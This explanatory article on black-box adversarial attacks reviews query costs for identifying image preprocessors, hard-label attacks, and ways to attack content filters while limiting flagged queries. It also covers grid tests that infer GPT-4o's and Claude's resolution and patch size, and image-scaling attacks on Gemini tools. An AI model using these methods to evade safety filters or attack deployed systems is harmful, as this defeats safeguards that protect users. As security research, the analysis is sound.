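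Some of the paper's figures also conflict. For targeted HSJA with the Bypassing Attack and nearest resizing, one table gives 23.5 and another about 33. The lower value may be a misprint, since the same attack has a value of 32.9 behind the crop, which should be equally easy to bypass. For targeted QEBA behind JPEG at quality 60, the best informed distance is 26.1 in one table and 21.0 in another. Results for one of the neural compressors, which uses attention layers, also differ between tables. Anyone who needs these values should rerun the experiments with the public code.

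## What identification costs, against the cost of attacking the bare model

The adapted attacks work only if the tester has identified the preprocessor, which takes queries before the first attack begins. Sitawarin and colleagues counted these queries on models from Hugging Face's public library. For each test, they randomly chose ten models that sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories and queried them through the public interface. Most of the models come with published preprocessing settings.

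| What the tester has to find | Mean queries | Standard deviation | Mean minus 40 for the unstable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any resize from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 | 543 | 592 |
| Any center crop | 52.0 | 1.3 | 12 |
| Any JPEG quality from 50 to 100 | 70.0 | 22.8 | 30 |
| A resize from the list of typical settings | 48.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |

Identifying a crop takes about 50 queries because a binary search can find its size. Typical resizes also take about 50, but because the list of candidates is short. An arbitrary resize takes nearly 13 times as many on average. Sitawarin and colleagues write that "resize" extraction is particularly efficient because of the binary search, which is easy to misread because that explanation applies only to crops.

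The table gives the length of each search but no error rate, because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten answers in each test were right. The paper also doesn't specify whether the models in the JPEG test recompressed images themselves or the researchers added that step.

### Where the queries go

The last column of the table is calculated, not measured. Building the unstable pair takes about 40 queries whatever the candidate list contains, so the remaining queries in each mean must be used to test candidates.

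About 12 queries remain for the crop. Seven halvings are enough to choose among 101 whole percentages, so a tester who submits both images of the pair each time needs 14 queries. A binary search takes nearly the same number of steps wherever the answer lies, which explains the small standard deviation of 1.3. Such a small deviation also means that building the pair takes almost the same number of queries on every model.

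The other three searches try candidates one at a time, so on average they should reach the right one about halfway through the list. For JPEG, which has 51 whole-number qualities, the average is 26 candidates, and 30 queries remain. For the typical list of 14 candidates, the average is 7.5, and 8.7 queries remain. For the full range of 1,202 candidates, the average is about 600, and 592 queries remain.

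All three averages are therefore close to one query per candidate, which is surprisingly few. If each upload has an even chance of changing its label, ruling out a wrong candidate takes two queries on average. Checking half the full list would then take about 1,200 queries, twice as many as in the experiment.

Nearly every wrong resize may change the first label, or the right setting may have come early in the list. If the search starts at 200 pixels and works upward, and the models use the seven typical sizes equally often, the right setting is about the 233rd candidate on average. The 592 queries then allow 2.5 per candidate, which would give a standard deviation of roughly 470 queries. If each candidate instead took one query and the right setting were equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the standard deviation would be only 347. The measured value is 543, so an early position fits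 better, although the paper doesn't state the search order.

Ten models are too few to settle it, because the average of 632 has a standard error of about 170. Another ten models could easily average 450 or 800.

A search that needed only the theoretical minimum of 11 yes-or-no answers would bring the total to about 51 queries, including those for the pair. The 2019 hidden-picture search used 150 probes for a list of 600 settings. The figure of 592 queries is therefore specific to one search method, and a better method could need fewer.

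### What a good candidate list saves

The typical list cuts the total number of queries by a factor of 13 and the number used on candidates from 592 to 8.7. Building the pair takes four fifths of the remaining queries, so an even shorter list would save few queries.

This is the saving when the list includes the model's actual preprocessing setting. Sitawarin and colleagues don't say how many of the ten test models used a setting outside the list. A company that trained its own network at an unusual input size could easily be using one that isn't on it.

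If the true resize is missing from the short list but within the full range, the tester loses little. Ruling out the 14 listed candidates takes one query each, and the search then moves on to the other 1,188. The total averages about 648 queries, compared with 632 without the short list. If the short list contains the right answer nine times in ten, starting with it lowers the expected total to about 109 queries. Even at five times in ten, the expected total is about 350.

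It is worse if the true preprocessor is on neither list, for example because the server resizes with a filter that the tester never considered. The tester can then try all 1,202 candidates, use more than 1,200 queries and find no match, which at least shows that the lists are incomplete. The tester may instead accept a wrong candidate that happens to pass, and the error then shows up only later, when the attack performs worse than it should.

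Every new kind of uncertainty makes the list of candidates longer. For example, two libraries can implement "bilinear" differently. Distinguishing two versions of each filter doubles the short list of typical candidates from 14 to 28 and the full list from 1,202 to 2,404. This adds an average of about 7 queries for the short list and about 600 for the full one.

The published averages also assume that the tester knows what kind of operation to look for. A tester who doesn't know might search for a crop and then try all 51 JPEG qualities before turning to resizing. At one query per candidate, this adds about 63 queries to the search for a resize. That is a small increase on an average of 632 queries, but it more than doubles an average of 48.7.

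A tester can identify several preprocessing steps one at a time with the same unstable pair, so the query counts for the steps add instead of multiplying. Testing every combination of 14 resizes and 128 crop sizes would mean 1,792 candidates. Identifying a crop followed by a typical resize should take about 40 + 12 + 9, or 61 queries, based on the published means. This saving may not carry over to other kinds of models. One probe of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, took 48,000 queries.

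### Spreading the cost over many images

The tester only has to identify the preprocessing once, so identification accounts for a smaller share of the queries as the tester attacks more images. If identification takes I queries and each of n attacks takes B, identification increases the total number of queries by the fraction I/(nB).

| Queries per attack | Images | Added by 632 queries | Added by 48.7 queries |
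|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 12.6% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 1 | 126% | 9.7% |
| 500 | 100 | 1.3% | 0.1% |

At 500 queries per image, an unrestricted resize search takes more queries than the first attack. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how the tester would otherwise use those queries.

When a model uses nearest-neighbor resizing from 1024 pixels, identifying the resizing is worth the 632 queries it takes, even to attack a single image. Knowing the resizing makes targeted QEBA's distance about 4.5 times smaller at every query budget that Sitawarin and colleagues tested, so using those 632 queries to extend an attack that ignores the resizing would not help much.

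The benefit of identification is less clear for JPEG at quality 60. At 500 queries, knowing about the compression reduces the distance by a factor of only 1.1, and finding the quality setting takes another 70 queries, or 14 percent more. An unaware attack with 570 queries might do about as well on one image. Over a hundred images, though, identification adds less than one query per image, so even a small gain justifies it. With 10,000 queries per image, the gain grows to a factor of 2.5, while the 70 queries add 0.7 percent to the first attack.

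Tuning the attack takes more queries than identifying the preprocessor. Testing one more step size on a single image takes 5,000 queries, about eight times as many as the full resize search. Sitawarin and colleagues also note that knowing the preprocessor quickly narrows the range of good settings. A tester who plans to tune should therefore identify the preprocessor first.

### Newer attacks need fewer queries on the bare model

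The budget of 5,000 queries per image comes from experiments with attacks published between 2017 and 2020. If newer attacks need fewer queries, identification makes up a larger share of the total.

In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present ARS-OPT, an attack that makes better use of each estimated direction. It builds on Sign-OPT, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest, and adds momentum, a running record of past updates. In each round, ARS-OPT blends the current direction with the momentum to anticipate where the search is heading. It estimates the next step at that blended direction, then updates both the current direction and the momentum.

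A second version, PARS-OPT, also uses surrogate models, which are other networks the attacker has full access to. The attacker computes promising directions on the surrogates without querying the target, then queries the target to measure how well each direction works. The suffix "-S" marks versions that draw their random directions from a coarse 56 by 56 grid, much as QEBA does.

Xu and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to attack the convolutional network Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer. The table shows mean Euclidean distances for untargeted attacks.

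| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

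With two surrogates, PARS-OPT gets further in 2,000 queries on Inception-v4 than HSJA does in 10,000. Without surrogates, momentum helps on the Swin Transformer, but on Inception-v4 ARS-OPT ends slightly behind Sign-OPT, and the older QEBA beats ARS-OPT-S at both query budgets. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealized form of their algorithm converges faster than Sign-OPT, but the proof assumes that the distance to the boundary is a smooth, convex function of the direction, which isn't guaranteed for real networks.

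Surrogates also have to resemble the target. Against the Swin Transformer, using a convolutional ResNet-50 as the only surrogate gave a distance of 29.26 after 2,000 queries. Adding another transformer as a surrogate reduced the distance to 12.73.

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was harder to attack. PARS-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 48.7 percent of images within 2,000 queries and 78.8 percent within 10,000, while Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4 percent within 10,000. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the altered image's distance from the original is below √(0.001·d), where d is the number of pixel values. This limit is 12.3 for a 224 by 224 color image.

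The attacker has no preprocessor to discover in these experiments. The ImageNet photographs were already 299 by 299 pixels when the attacks began. If a tester needs 2,000 queries per image, the full resize search adds 32 percent to the number of queries for the first attack, and the typical list adds 2.4 percent.

Attacks can need far fewer queries when the rule for success is looser. DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), may change every pixel value by up to 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. Without using any queries, it derives a starting pattern of increases and decreases from the photograph's mix of smooth and fine detail. It then reverses the signs in groups of neighboring pixels and keeps the reversals that bring the decision boundary closer.

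Against a ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on 55 percent of 200 ImageNet photographs within 50 queries, 66 percent within 100 and 92 percent within 500. ADBA, the strongest older attack in the comparison, reached 22.5, 49.5 and 87.5 percent at the same limits. DPAttack's successes within 500 queries took 97 queries on average, with a median of 29. These figures exclude failed attacks, which use all 500 queries. Including them raises the mean to about 129.

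Half of the successful attacks took fewer queries than a tester needs just to build an unstable pair. The full resize search takes about as many queries as attacking five images, but spread over a hundred images, it adds only about 6 queries per image.

DPAttack is fast partly because it may make large changes to the image. If every value in a 224 by 224 color image moves by 0.05, the Euclidean distance is 19.4. HSJA's changes averaged 3.6 on the bare ResNet-18 after 5,000 queries. A tester who wants changes that small can't use DPAttack's query counts to estimate how many queries they will need.

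Under the looser rule, hidden resizing should weaken an attack less than the sevenfold loss in Euclidean distance suggests. This follows from the definitions. Changing pixels that nearest-neighbor resizing drops increases the Euclidean distance, but the rule limits each value separately, so the pixels that resizing keeps can still change by the full 0.05. Averaging can cancel part of the change, though.

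Liu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of a preprocessor in their main laboratory tests, but they did attack four commercial image-labeling services, where the queries had to pass through whatever processing the companies use. One version of DPAttack succeeded on 75 to 100 percent of images, depending on the service, with an average of about 20 queries. No one outside the companies can tell how much the preprocessing slowed it down. Still, a tester who accepts image changes as large as DPAttack's may finish the attack before identifying the preprocessor could save any queries.

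### When some queries cost more than others

All these counts treat queries as equally expensive. On a system that filters harmful content, they aren't. An upload that the filter accepts costs almost nothing, while one that it flags can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags, c₀ the basic cost of a query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flagged one. What counts is the filter's label. A harmless picture that the filter wrongly blocks is a flagged query, and a successful adversarial example is not.

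Debenedetti and colleagues counted flagged queries on ImageNet by treating each image's original class as the one the filter blocks. To reach a median distance of 10, HSJA made 1,752 queries, of which the filter flagged 953. The Boundary Attack made 4,555, with 3,843 flagged, and OPT, the predecessor of Sign-OPT, made 9,731, with 4,975 flagged. OPT therefore makes more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack. But if a flagged query costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, OPT is only 1.3 times as expensive, because the filter flags 51 percent of its queries and 84 percent of the Boundary Attack's.

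The best way to find the boundary between an accepted image and a blocked one also depends on how important it is to avoid flagged queries. Binary search needs the fewest queries, but about half of them are flagged. A line search starts at the accepted image and moves toward the blocked one in small steps until the label changes, so the filter flags only the last query. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one egg to break. If the attacker can accept two flagged queries, or two broken eggs, the search can take large steps until the first one, then small steps within the last large step.

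Suppose the search has to locate the boundary to within one thousandth of the way between the two images.

| Search | Queries, at most | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | About 5 |
| Line search in two stages | 63 | 2 |
| Line search in one stage | 1,000 | 1 |

With these numbers, binary search has the lowest weighted total of queries when a flagged query counts as less than about 18 ordinary ones. The two-stage search has the lowest total between about 18 and 940, and the one-stage search does above that. On a service that accepts 8-bit files, there may be at most 255 steps to search, which lowers the thresholds to about 12 and 220.

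Line searches do little to reduce HSJA's flagged queries, because nearly all of its queries are single checks of random directions, and about half of those are flagged whatever the attacker does. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced these checks with line searches that measure the full distance. This reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged queries by 350 to 1,400. They consider this worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

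RayS, which like DPAttack limits the change to each pixel value, adapts far better because it uses 64 percent of its queries to measure distances. Its modified version cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 but used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries overall.

Identification can have a much lower total than an attack by this measure, because the tester can choose the images. On a service with many harmless categories, the tester can build the unstable pair from two harmless photographs, and the filter should flag few or none of the queries. If a flagged query counts as 100 ordinary ones, the 632 queries of a full resize search then add up to less than 1 percent of the total for a single HSJA attack.

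An attacker can't avoid blocked queries when a filter answers only "allowed" or "blocked". One image of every unstable pair must be blocked, so about half the identification queries will probably be blocked. If every query counts equally, the full resize search takes about a third as many queries as an HSJA attack, and a search of the typical list takes about 3 percent as many.

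## Recovering image resolution and patch size in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. Identifying a preprocessor from class labels relies on the system always giving the same answer to the same image, because one changed label is enough to reject a candidate preprocessor. But Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) observed in *Steal the Patch Size*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that commercial vision-language models' answers can vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness.

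The tester can choose the question. For example, Hu and colleagues upload grids of colored squares and ask the system for the grid's size. A single answer is weak evidence, but the share of correct answers drops at regular intervals as the squares get larger. The interval depends on how the system resizes the image and divides it into patches.

### Resizing, then cutting into patches

*How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) lists three common kinds of preprocessing for vision-language models. Fixed-resolution preprocessing resizes every image to one preset size. Dynamic-resolution preprocessing lets the size vary with the upload and largely preserves the scale of the content. Tile-based preprocessing resizes the image to fit a grid and cuts it into tiles, sometimes adding a small version of the whole image.

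The model's vision transformer, the network that encodes images, then cuts the result into non-overlapping square patches and turns each one into a vector. The patch size P is the side length of a patch in pixels. Resizing belongs to the preprocessor t, and cutting into patches is the first step of the model f, so Hu and colleagues learn something about both by recovering the resolution and patch size.

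Two public models show typical values. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-13B pads images to a square, resizes them to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, so P is 14. InternVL3.5-14B takes 448 by 448 pixels and cuts them into a 32 by 32 grid, which also gives P = 14. It then merges each block of 2 by 2 patches into one visual token, the unit the language model receives.

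### Why counting fails at regular intervals

Suppose the patches are 16 pixels wide and the image contains a 6 by 6 grid with cells of 48 pixels. The lines between cells fall at pixels 48, 96, 144, 192 and 240, which are all multiples of 16, so every patch lies inside a single cell and has one color. If the cells are 50 pixels wide, the lines fall at 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250, and each one cuts through a row or column of patches.

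Hu and colleagues argue that a model counts cells mainly by detecting the edges between them, so it fails when no patch contains an edge. This happens whenever the cell size D, measured after any resizing, is a multiple of the patch size P. As the tester increases D, accuracy should drop at P, 2P, 3P and so on.

The colors have to make the task moderately hard. Hu and colleagues give each cell one of eight colors at random, with red, green and blue each fully on or fully off. With many more colors, a model could count the different colors in one row without using the edges. A model guesses at every cell size if there are too few colors, so there is no drop.

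Their explanation that cutting the image into patches erases the boundaries is probably too strong, because neighboring patches still have different colors. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read grid colors from the vision encoders of two public models. With one cell per 16-pixel patch, it read a 32 by 32 grid perfectly. The complete models had to write out the colors in text, and neither could transcribe even a 9 by 9 grid without error. The small network read cells more easily when they lined up with the patches, although it was trained for the task and already knew the size of the grid. The color information evidently survives the cutting, but the language model fails to use it.

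The method works under either explanation, since it only requires the drops to recur at multiples of the patch size.

### First stage: sweep the cell size

The tester fixes the grid at 6 by 6, tries about 40 cell sizes and measures accuracy at each. Hu and colleagues used 200 random grids per cell size and repeated the experiment six times.

The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 dropped at cell sizes of 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, which implies a patch size of 14. Claude 4.5's accuracy dropped at the same sizes, despite its stronger reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy dropped at 32, 48, 64 and 80 pixels, implying a patch size of 16, and grids of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 gave the same result. Among public models, Qwen3-VL 30B's accuracy dropped at 48, 64 and 80 pixels, also implying 16, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B's dropped most consistently at multiples of 14.

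Qwen2.5-VL also had low accuracy over wider ranges of cell sizes. One possible cause is rounding. If a system rounds the image's width to the nearest multiple of 28, grids that are 246, 252 and 258 pixels wide, with cells of 41, 42 and 43 pixels, all become 252 pixels wide and line up with the patches.

A regular pattern of drops shows that the cells keep their scale when they reach the model, which Hu and colleagues take as the sign of dynamic resolution. GPT-4o had no such pattern. A fixed resolution would explain this, because the grid is six cells wide and fills the whole upload. If the system resizes every upload to S by S pixels, each cell becomes S/6 pixels wide, whatever size the tester chose. With S = 512, each cell is always 85.3 pixels wide.

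### A permutation test for the period

Picking out a period by eye invites wishful thinking, so Hu and colleagues test each candidate period T statistically. They split the measured accuracies into those at cell sizes divisible by T and all the others, then compute

t(T) = (ȳ₀ − ȳ₁) / √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁),

where ȳ₀, s₀² and n₀ are the mean, variance and number of accuracies at multiples of T, and ȳ₁, s₁² and n₁ are the same for the rest. A strongly negative value means that accuracy is lower at the multiples.

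To see how easily chance could produce such a value, they shuffle the accuracies among the cell sizes B times and recompute t(T) after each shuffle. The p-value is

p(T) = (1 + number of shuffles with a value as low or lower) / (B + 1).

The test needs no assumption about how the accuracies are distributed. Hu and colleagues choose the period with the smallest p-value.

For GPT-4.1-mini, a period of 16 has p = 0.0001. The next best is 8, with p = 0.01, as expected, since every multiple of 16 is also a multiple of 8. No other listed candidate has p below 0.24.

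The p-value can't rank two very strong candidates, because with B shuffles it can never be smaller than 1/(B + 1). With 9,999 shuffles that limit is 0.0001, the lowest value in the published results.

### Second stage: pad the grid when resizing hides the period

To bring the drops back, the tester places the grid in the top left corner of a larger black canvas, L pixels on a side, and keeps L fixed while changing D. The system now shrinks or enlarges every upload by the same factor, S/L, so a cell of D pixels becomes D · S/L pixels wide. Accuracy drops when this is a multiple of P, which happens at multiples of

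T(L) = PL/S.

Dividing L by the measured period therefore gives S/P, the number of patches along one side of the resized image.

The padding can affect accuracy. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, placed pictures on larger white canvases and found that accuracy fell by up to 10 percent and was lower for pictures in the top left corner than for centered ones. This effect shouldn't create a false period, because the tester compares cell sizes on the same canvas.

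On a canvas of size L = 448, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped at 28, 42, 56 and 70 pixels. These drops are 14 pixels apart, so the ratio of image resolution to patch size, S/P, is 448/14 = 32. The period on a canvas of any other size L should then be L/32, and Hu and colleagues tested this prediction on three more canvases.

| Canvas L | Predicted period | Period found | t(T) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
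| 448 | – | 14 | −2.53 | 0.0001 |
| 480 | 15 | 15 | −1.66 | 0.0001 |
| 512 | 16 | 16 | −2.37 | 0.0001 |
| 544 | 17 | 17 | −1.57 | 0.01 |

The first canvas (L = 448) alone would not have identified the period, because 21 also has p = 0.0001 there and its t value of −4.82 is stronger than that of 14. But a 6 by 6 grid fits on this canvas only if its cells are at most 74 pixels wide, which leaves at most three multiples of 21 to average, and one of them, 42, is also a multiple of 14. If the true period were 21, the period at L = 512 would also have to be 24, which has a p-value of 0.29.

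The result at L = 544 is weak by itself. If Hu and colleagues tested the same 20 candidate periods as they did for Claude, at least one would reach p = 0.01 by chance about 18 percent of the time. The result is more convincing because 17 had already been predicted from the first canvas.

### Third stage: choose among the resolutions

Many combinations of resolution and patch size have a ratio of 32. Hu and colleagues considered 448/14, 480/15, 512/16 and 544/17. More padding can't distinguish them, because resolution and patch size affect the period only through their ratio.

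They therefore tested how consistent the answers were. For each test image, they recorded the answer to the original upload, then resized the image to each candidate resolution and asked again. If the system resizes to 512 pixels, an image already 512 pixels wide passes through unchanged, so the model receives nearly the same input as it did from the original. Resizing to 448 first adds another round of interpolation, which is more likely to change the answer. The same test can be done with labels instead of text answers, by uploading a preprocessor's own output and checking whether the label stays the same.

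To compare two candidates, Hu and colleagues count the images where only one of them reproduces the original answer. If the two candidates win Y_a and Y_b times, the test statistic is

z = (Y_a − Y_b) / √(Y_a + Y_b),

and a value above about 3.1 counts as significant. Against 448, the candidate 512 won 320 times and lost 109 times, with 771 ties. This gives z = 211/√429 = 10.2.

Candidate 512 also beat 480 by 383 to 118 and 544 by 413 to 125. Its wins over both smaller and larger sizes rule out the explanation that more pixels make the answers more stable. The paper prints z = 13.3 for the comparison with 544, but the counts give 12.4, which doesn't affect the conclusion. None of the comparisons among the other three candidates had a z above 1.2. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o resizes images to 512 by 512 pixels and uses 16-pixel patches.

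The test can identify only the four sizes on its list. A resolution of 1024 with 32-pixel patches has the same ratio, and so does 256 with 8-pixel patches, but neither was on the list.

The third stage is necessary because two models with different resolutions can produce the same periods. On canvases of 448 and 512 pixels, InternVL3.5 30B had periods of 14 and 16, the same as GPT-4o. The consistency test favored a resolution of 448 for InternVL3.5 30B, which matches the published resolution of the 14B version.

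The procedure assumes the system doesn't crop. The tester can check this by placing marks or short words near each edge of an image and asking the model to report them.

### Settings that public documents confirm

Anyone can compare the results for Qwen and InternVL with the models' published configurations. The companies' documentation for the commercial models confirms some of the inferred settings but is harder to reconcile with others.

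OpenAI's developer guide *Images and vision* lists a 512 by 512 version of the image at the "low" detail setting, which Hu and colleagues used by default, and this agrees with their result for GPT-4o. For GPT-4.1-mini, the guide describes resizing only above certain limits, but it gives a patch size of 32 pixels instead of 16. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* also describes no resizing for images within its limits, and one visual token per block of 28 by 28 pixels.

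| Model | Inferred resizing | Inferred patch size | What public information adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Dynamic | 16 | Open configuration |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Dynamic | 14 | Open configuration |
| InternVL3.5 30B | Fixed, 448 | 14 | Both values match the 14B version |
| GPT-4o | Fixed, 512 | 16 | Resolution confirmed at "low" detail, patch size not given |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Dynamic | 16 | Dynamic resizing confirmed, patches given as 32 |
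| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | Dynamic | 14 | Dynamic resizing confirmed, patches given as 28 |

The documented patch sizes for GPT-4.1-mini and Claude are exactly twice the inferred ones, which patch merging could explain. InternVL3.5 merges 2 by 2 patches into one token, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, yet its accuracy dropped at the 14-pixel period of the original patches. If the commercial models also merge patches, the documented sizes may be those of the merged tokens that the companies charge for. This is a guess, since neither company's guide mentions merging.

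The documented sizes could also be the real patch sizes. With 28-pixel patches, a grid with 42-pixel cells still has every second line on a patch boundary, so accuracy might drop for that grid too, though less than with 56-pixel cells. Comparing the size of the drops at odd and even multiples of 14 would help determine whether the documented sizes are the real ones.

If the "low" setting converted every image to 512 by 512, the unpadded sweep of GPT-4.1-mini should have been as flat as GPT-4o's, but it wasn't. With GPT-4.1-mini, small images may keep their original size, or the setting may have had no effect.

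### Evidence from newer models

Hu and colleagues tested systems as recent as Claude 4.5 and Qwen3-VL. Evidence on later commercial models is informal. In *What happens when you ask LLMs what they see*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user uploaded a checkerboard aligned with the patch grid. GPT-4.1 described it correctly, while GPT-4.1-mini described a cartoon dog on one attempt and a person sitting cross-legged on another. GPT-5-mini described an almost blank white image, and GPT-5-nano described a black one. In another thread, *GPT-5.2*, a user reported that GPT-5.1 recognized such a checkerboard but GPT-5.2 described it as completely black.

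These are single images without controls. They suggest that the blind spot persisted in models newer than GPT-4.1-mini, but they don't establish a patch size.

In principle, newer models can still count well enough for the method to work. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini transcribed 97.3 percent of 6 by 6 grids without error, and Gemini-3-Flash transcribed 99.0 percent. Those grids had cells of about 85 pixels, so the results don't show what happens when the cells align with the patches.

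A tester can look up the size limits for many newer models. OpenAI's guide covers models up to GPT-5.5, and its *Image input token and cost calculator* includes GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Vision* gives different limits for Claude 4.7 and later models than for earlier ones. A 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot reaches the later models at full size but is scaled down to 1456 by 819 for the earlier ones.

A model's documentation doesn't cover everything an application built on it does, though. The application may resize the image before sending it to the model, and users would have no published rule for that step.

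Tile-based models offer another possible signal. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, resized images by one pixel in height or width, which changed the number of tiles or the arrangement of tokens in some cases but not others. Across seven public models and four question sets, answers switched between correct and incorrect an average of 5.59 percentage points more often when the arrangement changed than when it did not.

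Lin and colleagues also changed the arrangement while keeping the image fixed, and this caused more switches than changing the image did. A tester could in principle find the image sizes where answers become less stable and infer the tiling rule from them. This would take many queries, since the effect was statistically clear in 11 of 12 comparisons with 512 image pairs, but in only two of eight with fewer than 100 pairs. No one appears to have tried this on a closed model.

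### 48,000 queries, or about 8,000

A full sweep tests 40 cell sizes with 1,200 images each, for a total of 48,000 queries. Hu and colleagues used that many images to get narrow error bars, but they say about 200 per cell size are enough to show the effect. That would take 8,000 queries, which they estimate would cost roughly $10 to $50, depending on the provider and the length of the answers.

The smaller number is plausible. If a model is right half the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 3.5 percentage points with 200 images and 1.4 points with 1,200. A drop of 20 points would stand out in either case.

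These figures cover only one configuration. Testing GPT-4o required one unpadded sweep and four padded ones, for a total of 240,000 queries at full precision or 40,000 in the coarser version. At the same prices, the coarser version would cost 50 to 250 dollars. The consistency test adds about 6,000 queries if it uses 1,200 images in five versions each.

A more selective search, which Hu and colleagues didn't try, should need far fewer queries. Once the first canvas gives a ratio of 32, the tester knows where the drops should be on every other canvas and could test just those cell sizes and a few neighbors. Testing eight cell sizes with 200 images each would take 1,600 queries per additional canvas.

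Even 8,000 queries is more than 100 times the 48.7 queries that Sitawarin and colleagues needed to find a typical resize from class labels. The grid method needs more because it has to estimate a percentage at every cell size.

The number of tokens a provider bills for an image is a clue that is easier to obtain. In the *GPT-5.2* thread, the user noticed that an image was billed as 273 tokens, up from 70 with the previous model, and concluded that OpenAI had switched from tiles to patches. OpenAI's guide now lists GPT-5.2 among the models with a patch budget.

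The token price of an image can mislead about how a model represents it. *A Picture is Worth 170 Tokens*, a 2024 blog post, tested the guess that GPT-4o represented each image tile, for which OpenAI charged 170 tokens, as a 13 by 13 grid plus one extra vector. In tests with grids of colored shapes, GPT-4o read grids up to 5 by 5 perfectly but did no better than chance at 13 by 13, and the author abandoned the hypothesis.

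### Does the recovered information improve an attack?

Hu and colleagues tested whether knowing the preprocessing helps in a transfer attack, in which the attacker uses public models to design an altered image and hopes that it also fools the target. They altered 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition using three public image encoders, changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps. The target model described each altered photograph, and GPT-4.1 judged the description. An attack succeeded only if the description matched the attacker's chosen category and not the true one.

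The baseline attack searches for a change δ that minimizes the attack loss ℓ on the public models, averaged over random crops and flips. The version aimed at GPT-4o instead minimizes, under the same random crops and flips,

ℓ(π_GPT(x + δ)) − 0.5 · ℓ(π_Claude(x + δ)),

where π_GPT and π_Claude are the two systems' assumed preprocessing. The first term makes the attack work after GPT-4o's resizing. The second makes it fail after Claude's. To aim at Claude, the two change places.

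| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Aimed at GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Aimed at Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Sampling error wouldn't readily explain gains of 8 and 5 percentage points on 1,000 photographs. But the aimed attacks both assume specific preprocessing and add the second term, while the baseline does neither. Hu and colleagues report no version with only one of these changes, so the gains can't be credited to knowledge of the preprocessing alone.

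According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude doesn't resize images within its limits. If π_Claude leaves the photographs unchanged, the first term is identical to the baseline's objective, and the entire gain on Claude from 13.5 to 18.5 percent comes from the second term.

The attack's selectivity is better evidence that preprocessing matters. If the two assumed pipelines were the same, the formula would reduce to half of a single loss, and the attack could not favor one model over the other. Aiming the attack at GPT-4o cut its success on Claude by two thirds. Differences in resizing can therefore make an attack work better on one model than on another, but this result doesn't show that the tester needs to know the exact resolution. An attack designed for 448 pixels instead of 512 might have worked nearly as well.

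The patch size doesn't appear in the objective, so the transfer test gives no evidence that recovering it helps an attacker. The 512-pixel resolution was available from OpenAI's guide.

### Telling resizing methods apart with test patterns

Hu and colleagues recover the size of the resized image but not the formula that produces it. The security company Trail of Bits worked on the formula in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published in August 2025. Scaling an image can show the model content that the user does not see. Whether this happens depends on both the interpolation method and the library, because Pillow, PyTorch, OpenCV and TensorFlow implement the same methods differently. The company therefore had to identify both for each system it tested.

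Its test images contain checkerboards, concentric circles, vertical and horizontal bands, slanted edges and moiré patterns (fine repeating textures that produce false stripes when sampled too coarsely). Each resizing method leaves different traces on them, such as blur, halos around edges, false patterns, color errors or odd treatment of the image border.

For example, when a system uses nearest-neighbor resizing to halve a checkerboard with one-pixel squares, it keeps every second pixel in both directions. Those pixels all have the same color, so the result is solid black or solid white. Averaging each two-by-two block produces uniform gray. Bicubic resizing can give some neighboring pixels negative weights, which leaves light or dark halos beside sharp edges.

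Trail of Bits writes that the patterns were typically enough to determine both the algorithm and the implementation. The company tested several Google products, including the Gemini command-line tool and Vertex AI Studio, and the AI service Genspark. It then used the results to choose images that worked against those systems, which is indirect evidence that the identifications were usually close enough. It gives no query counts or error rates, so we can't compare its method with the grid sweep on reliability or the number of queries needed.

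## How identification fails, and how a defender can make it fail

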